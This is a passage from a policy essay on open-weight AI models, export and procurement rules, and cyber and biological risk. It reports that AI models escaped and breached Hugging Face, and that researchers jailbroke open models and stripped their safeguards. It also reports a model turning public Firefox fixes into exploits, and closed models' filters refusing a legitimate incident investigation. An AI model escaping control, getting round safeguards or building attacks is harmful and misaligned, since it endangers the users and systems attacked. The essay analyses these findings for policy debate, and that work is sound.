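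The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. The order is dated 24 July, the same day as the open letter, but the government published it only in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order exempts national security systems and does not apply to private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). It also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. That seems to include an American product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers and sends nothing to China.

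The chairmen go further and recommend keeping all Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also call for companies to list the models inside their products and for an American open-weight initiative. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

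Masnick's Linux argument is stronger against rules that burden every open model, including American ones, than against rules aimed only at Chinese models. The DeepSeek order is too narrow to determine which models developers worldwide build on. A ban on Chinese models in all federal contract work could reach much further, because a company that sells to the government may not want to maintain a second set of tools for its other customers. Developers abroad would keep using Qwen and Kimi, as Masnick predicts. But a rule against Chinese models doesn't stop an American company from releasing its own open models, and might even bring it customers.

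The second step may matter more to people who use open models. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but sources told The Business Times that it expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. The model is late, partly because American labs have become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or beyond.

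The mild view of chip controls that Masnick took in July now looks too generous by his own standards. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so a rule that slows Chinese labs, whatever its purpose, also slows the improvement in open models he is counting on. The effect may be smaller than the sources fear. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times that size.

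### Who will release the next one

The weakest part of Masnick's case is his confidence that AI will keep getting more open. Training a model like K3 takes far more money than volunteers have. They can compress a model or retrain it for a new task, but they depend on a few rich companies to release the original.

Masnick thinks Chinese companies embraced openness because they realized it might be the best way to win users from the American leaders. That incentive weakens with success, since a company that has already won its users has less need to give its best work away. The chairmen believe that Chinese developers have started to profit from their models. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, much as Meta's licence for Llama 2 did. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

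Meta's Muse Glimmer suits the home user Masnick has in mind better than a company looking for an American substitute for K3. It has a freer licence than Llama 2 had, but only about a ninetieth as many weights as K3 and less than a tenth of the 405 billion in the largest Llama 3.1 model. The House committees don't seem to know of any open model Meta has trained that rivals the best Chinese ones. The open letter Meta signed doesn't oblige it to release one either, because the signatories ask a lot of the government but make no promises about their own models.

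Masnick has a partial answer, since his copy of Qwen would still run his task list if every company stopped releasing open-weight models tomorrow. But it would fall further behind closed models each year, and people who wanted the latest abilities would probably go back to those.

Preventing that would take a steady supply of new models. In March Masnick mentioned Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text for training, but developers would still need money for computing power. The chairmen's American initiative could help, as could the public support for computing requested in the open letter. Masnick mainly asks that nobody slow open models down. He doesn't say who should pay for the next ones if Alibaba and Moonshot stop.

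## Whether open weights make AI safer

Masnick also believes that open weights make AI more secure, and this is where he and Amodei disagree most directly. In his July post on Techdirt, he relies on an old argument that software flaws get patched sooner when the code is public. If a company keeps the code secret, he writes, a flaw can stay open much longer, and criminals may be using it all that time. He adds that Americans have usually allowed a new technology and then worked out how to limit the harm, instead of trying to block every possible abuse in advance.

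He takes the rest of his case from the open letter that Microsoft published. The signatories argue that a closed model isn't safe just because it is closed. Intruders can break into it, customers can misuse it, and it can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If the world relies on a few closed models, a fault in one affects everyone who depends on it. Open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories also say that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models that are about as good.

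### What a developer gives up

In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei replies that once a model's weights are released, it is very difficult to put guardrails on the model or monitor its use, and nobody can withdraw the weights. He also doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. For example, he writes, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines.

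Masnick answers that Amodei treats AI as different from other software "without much evidence", apart from some "fear-mongering" about viruses. He is right that Amodei gives no evidence of a model that can do this, but Amodei doesn't claim to have proved it and wants testing before release to settle the question. Amodei has better grounds for saying that defence is slow. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, whereas somebody has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and then inject it into people.

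The loss of control isn't really in dispute, since the letter's signatories and the Chinese developer Zhipu both concede it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu acknowledged in August that it couldn't control how people modified or used its model GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

Being able to withdraw a model also has a drawback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to enforce the nationality rule, so it switched both models off worldwide. About 100 cybersecurity leaders protested that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Amodei considers the ability to switch off a model a safeguard, but Masnick sees it as a good reason to want a model that nobody can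 switch off.

### How far the software comparison goes

Open weights make it easier to find faults. A researcher who has the weights can run any number of tests without asking permission or risking an account ban, and can study the calculations inside the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute does some safety research that requires weights, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. But outsiders find faults in closed models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's refusals on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

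However, nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. A programmer can find the line that lets an intruder in and see why it does. A model's weights are billions of numbers with no readable instruction about helping hackers, so researchers learn about the model largely by watching what it does. This makes it much easier to show that a fault exists than that it is gone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research on why repairs can mislead: further training rarely removes an ability, and typically just covers it with a thin "wrapper" that a little more training can undo.

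Anyone can retrain an open model, so an outsider who finds a fault can try to fix it without waiting for the developer, as they would have to with a closed model. But some repairs require training the model from scratch on different data, which few outsiders can afford. Outsiders can also remove an open model's safeguards.

The comparison is weakest for copies that people have already downloaded. Linux users install patches because the flaws endanger their own computers. Some faults in AI models also endanger the user. If a hidden instruction on a web page can trick a company's model into leaking customer data, the company will want the repaired version. But a criminal whose copy helps him break into other people's computers has no reason to replace it with one that refuses. Masnick's argument therefore works for faults that hurt the user, but not for those that let the user hurt somebody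 else, which are the ones Amodei is worried about.

### Safeguards after a download

Many of a closed model's safeguards are outside the model. The developer can scan requests for signs of misuse and ban customers. Nobody can impose these measures on a private copy of an open-weight model, so it depends mainly on its training to refuse harmful requests. When AISI tested recent open models on hacking tasks, refusals barely slowed it down. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison. But GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting jailbreaks.

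Anthropic's researchers reported worse results for the next version. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the two government institutes, which do not, also found weak safeguards in open models.

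A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that could be misused. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version a small AI model then checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

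The filtered models did badly on questions related to biological weapons, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, they then trained the models on the missing subject. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

This is the best evidence that a developer can release weights and keep some protection in place, but the protection is far from complete. A model that never learned something can still use it when somebody supplies the text, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences the team tried withstood an attack that combined supplied text with further training. The models were also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and the protection may not work as reliably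 in a much more capable model. Amodei also sees promise in making open weights safer, and points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training.

Filtering probably suits biology much better than hacking. Most customers would hardly miss some specialized virology, but finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as ordinary programming, and defenders want a model that can do it. Zhipu instead trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities.

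### The Hugging Face breach

The best support for the open letter's claim about defenders came from the July attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models, which Masnick's post doesn't mention. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's machines, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

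Hugging Face noticed the intrusion partly because it uses AI to sort through security alerts. It also needed AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and find out what the intruder had done. It first tried closed frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the logs left the company's systems.

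According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse requests so it could test their hacking ability, and took about ten days to identify the problem. The letter's warning that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect was, if anything, too mild, since OpenAI initially missed this failure too.

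The breach shows that defenders sometimes need a capable model that won't refuse, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the weights. Mishcon de Reya recommends tiered access, in which a closed lab would give approved investigators a version with fewer restrictions. But a company under attack can't wait for approval. Hugging Face advises others to prepare a model they can run themselves before an attack, but says its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on closed models.

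Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, saying the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organization SaferAI, called this overstated, according to The Next Web. In this case GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand an attack, which is useful but different from stopping one.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has made it much cheaper to find flaws in software. Fasano and colleagues say that the organizations Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Zhipu reported that its GLM models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of these vulnerabilities were about 40 years old.

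Some of the flaws Zhipu found were in the core of Linux, whose code has been public since the 1990s. Masnick's history of open source is therefore too rosy, because publishing code lets people look for flaws but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Cheap models can now check code that volunteers never got round to reading, and Zhipu has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This may strengthen the argument that openness gets flaws found.

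However, these figures count flaws found, and a flaw remains dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it. Thousands of new reports can easily overwhelm the people who maintain the software. Attackers can also exploit the delay between fixing a flaw and delivering the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) demonstrated this with the browser Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes fixes to the code before it ships them to users, and an attacker can work backwards from a fix to the flaw.

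The researchers, from Epoch AI, had GLM-5.3 do this for six recent Firefox releases, and it produced a working attack on each for about $1,000. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening a prepared web page. Firefox has 200 million users, and publishing the fix early helped the attacker before it protected any of them. Mozilla could reduce the danger by shipping fixes faster, without making anything secret. But the experiment weakens Masnick's assumption that open code favours the defender, because AI has shortened the time an attacker needs and users don't update any faster.

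### Catching up with Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access because of its hacking ability. Masnick estimates that open models lag closed ones by six months to a year, so an open model would match it between October 2026 and April 2027. AISI later measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. With that shorter gap, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from this measurement how quickly open models would repeat the big jump closed models made in April.

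Kimi K3 had not caught up in July. AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so about half the time.

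GLM-5.3 came much closer. Zhipu announced it on 14 August but held the weights back for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, while selected security partners got early access. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks "have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026) described the result slightly more cautiously in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, so on this skill an open model arrived over a month before Masnick's earliest date.

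GLM-5.3 was still behind on a broader measure. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed it where closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from its release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. So by the end of August, an open model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks, but perhaps not at hacking as a whole.

In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in early autumn that the release of GLM-5.3 had tested this claim. More than a month after the weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had been open.

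Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* at the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October". He still largely defends his view but admits that he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He points out that an attack has to succeed at several stages. The Firefox attack, for instance, works only on people who visit the attacker's page.

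Wiblin's prediction, at least in its strongest form, has looked wrong so far. But two months is too short to rule out harm from open weights, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not know how they were attacked. The October disclosures don't settle the question either, since defenders looking for flaws also produce many disclosures.

### Allowing first and restricting later

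Scott Alexander supports Masnick's appeal to history, although he takes the danger of AI far more seriously than Masnick does. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander predicts that open weights probably won't last, but he opposes spending political effort on an early ban. He argues that governments hate preparing for disasters and overreact once one begins. If criminals do billions of dollars of damage with an open model, he expects politicians to restrict such models long before the internet collapses. He is also less afraid of an open model turning against people, because closed models are about six months ahead. If developers have aligned those closed models to do what people intend, the models could warn of the danger and help prepare for it.

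He expects governments to react in time to bioterrorism too. AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first and provoke a response. He admits that this could fail because bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack during the short period when it would still be small.

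Waiting has another problem, which neither Alexander nor Masnick deals with. After an attack, a government can forbid the next release, but the model that helped the attacker will still be on thousands of hard drives. This may be tolerable for hacking, because programmers will fix many of the flaws an old model can find and defenders will have newer models, so the old one should gradually become less dangerous. A model that can help make a pandemic virus would stay dangerous much longer, because protecting people from a virus takes longer than fixing software.
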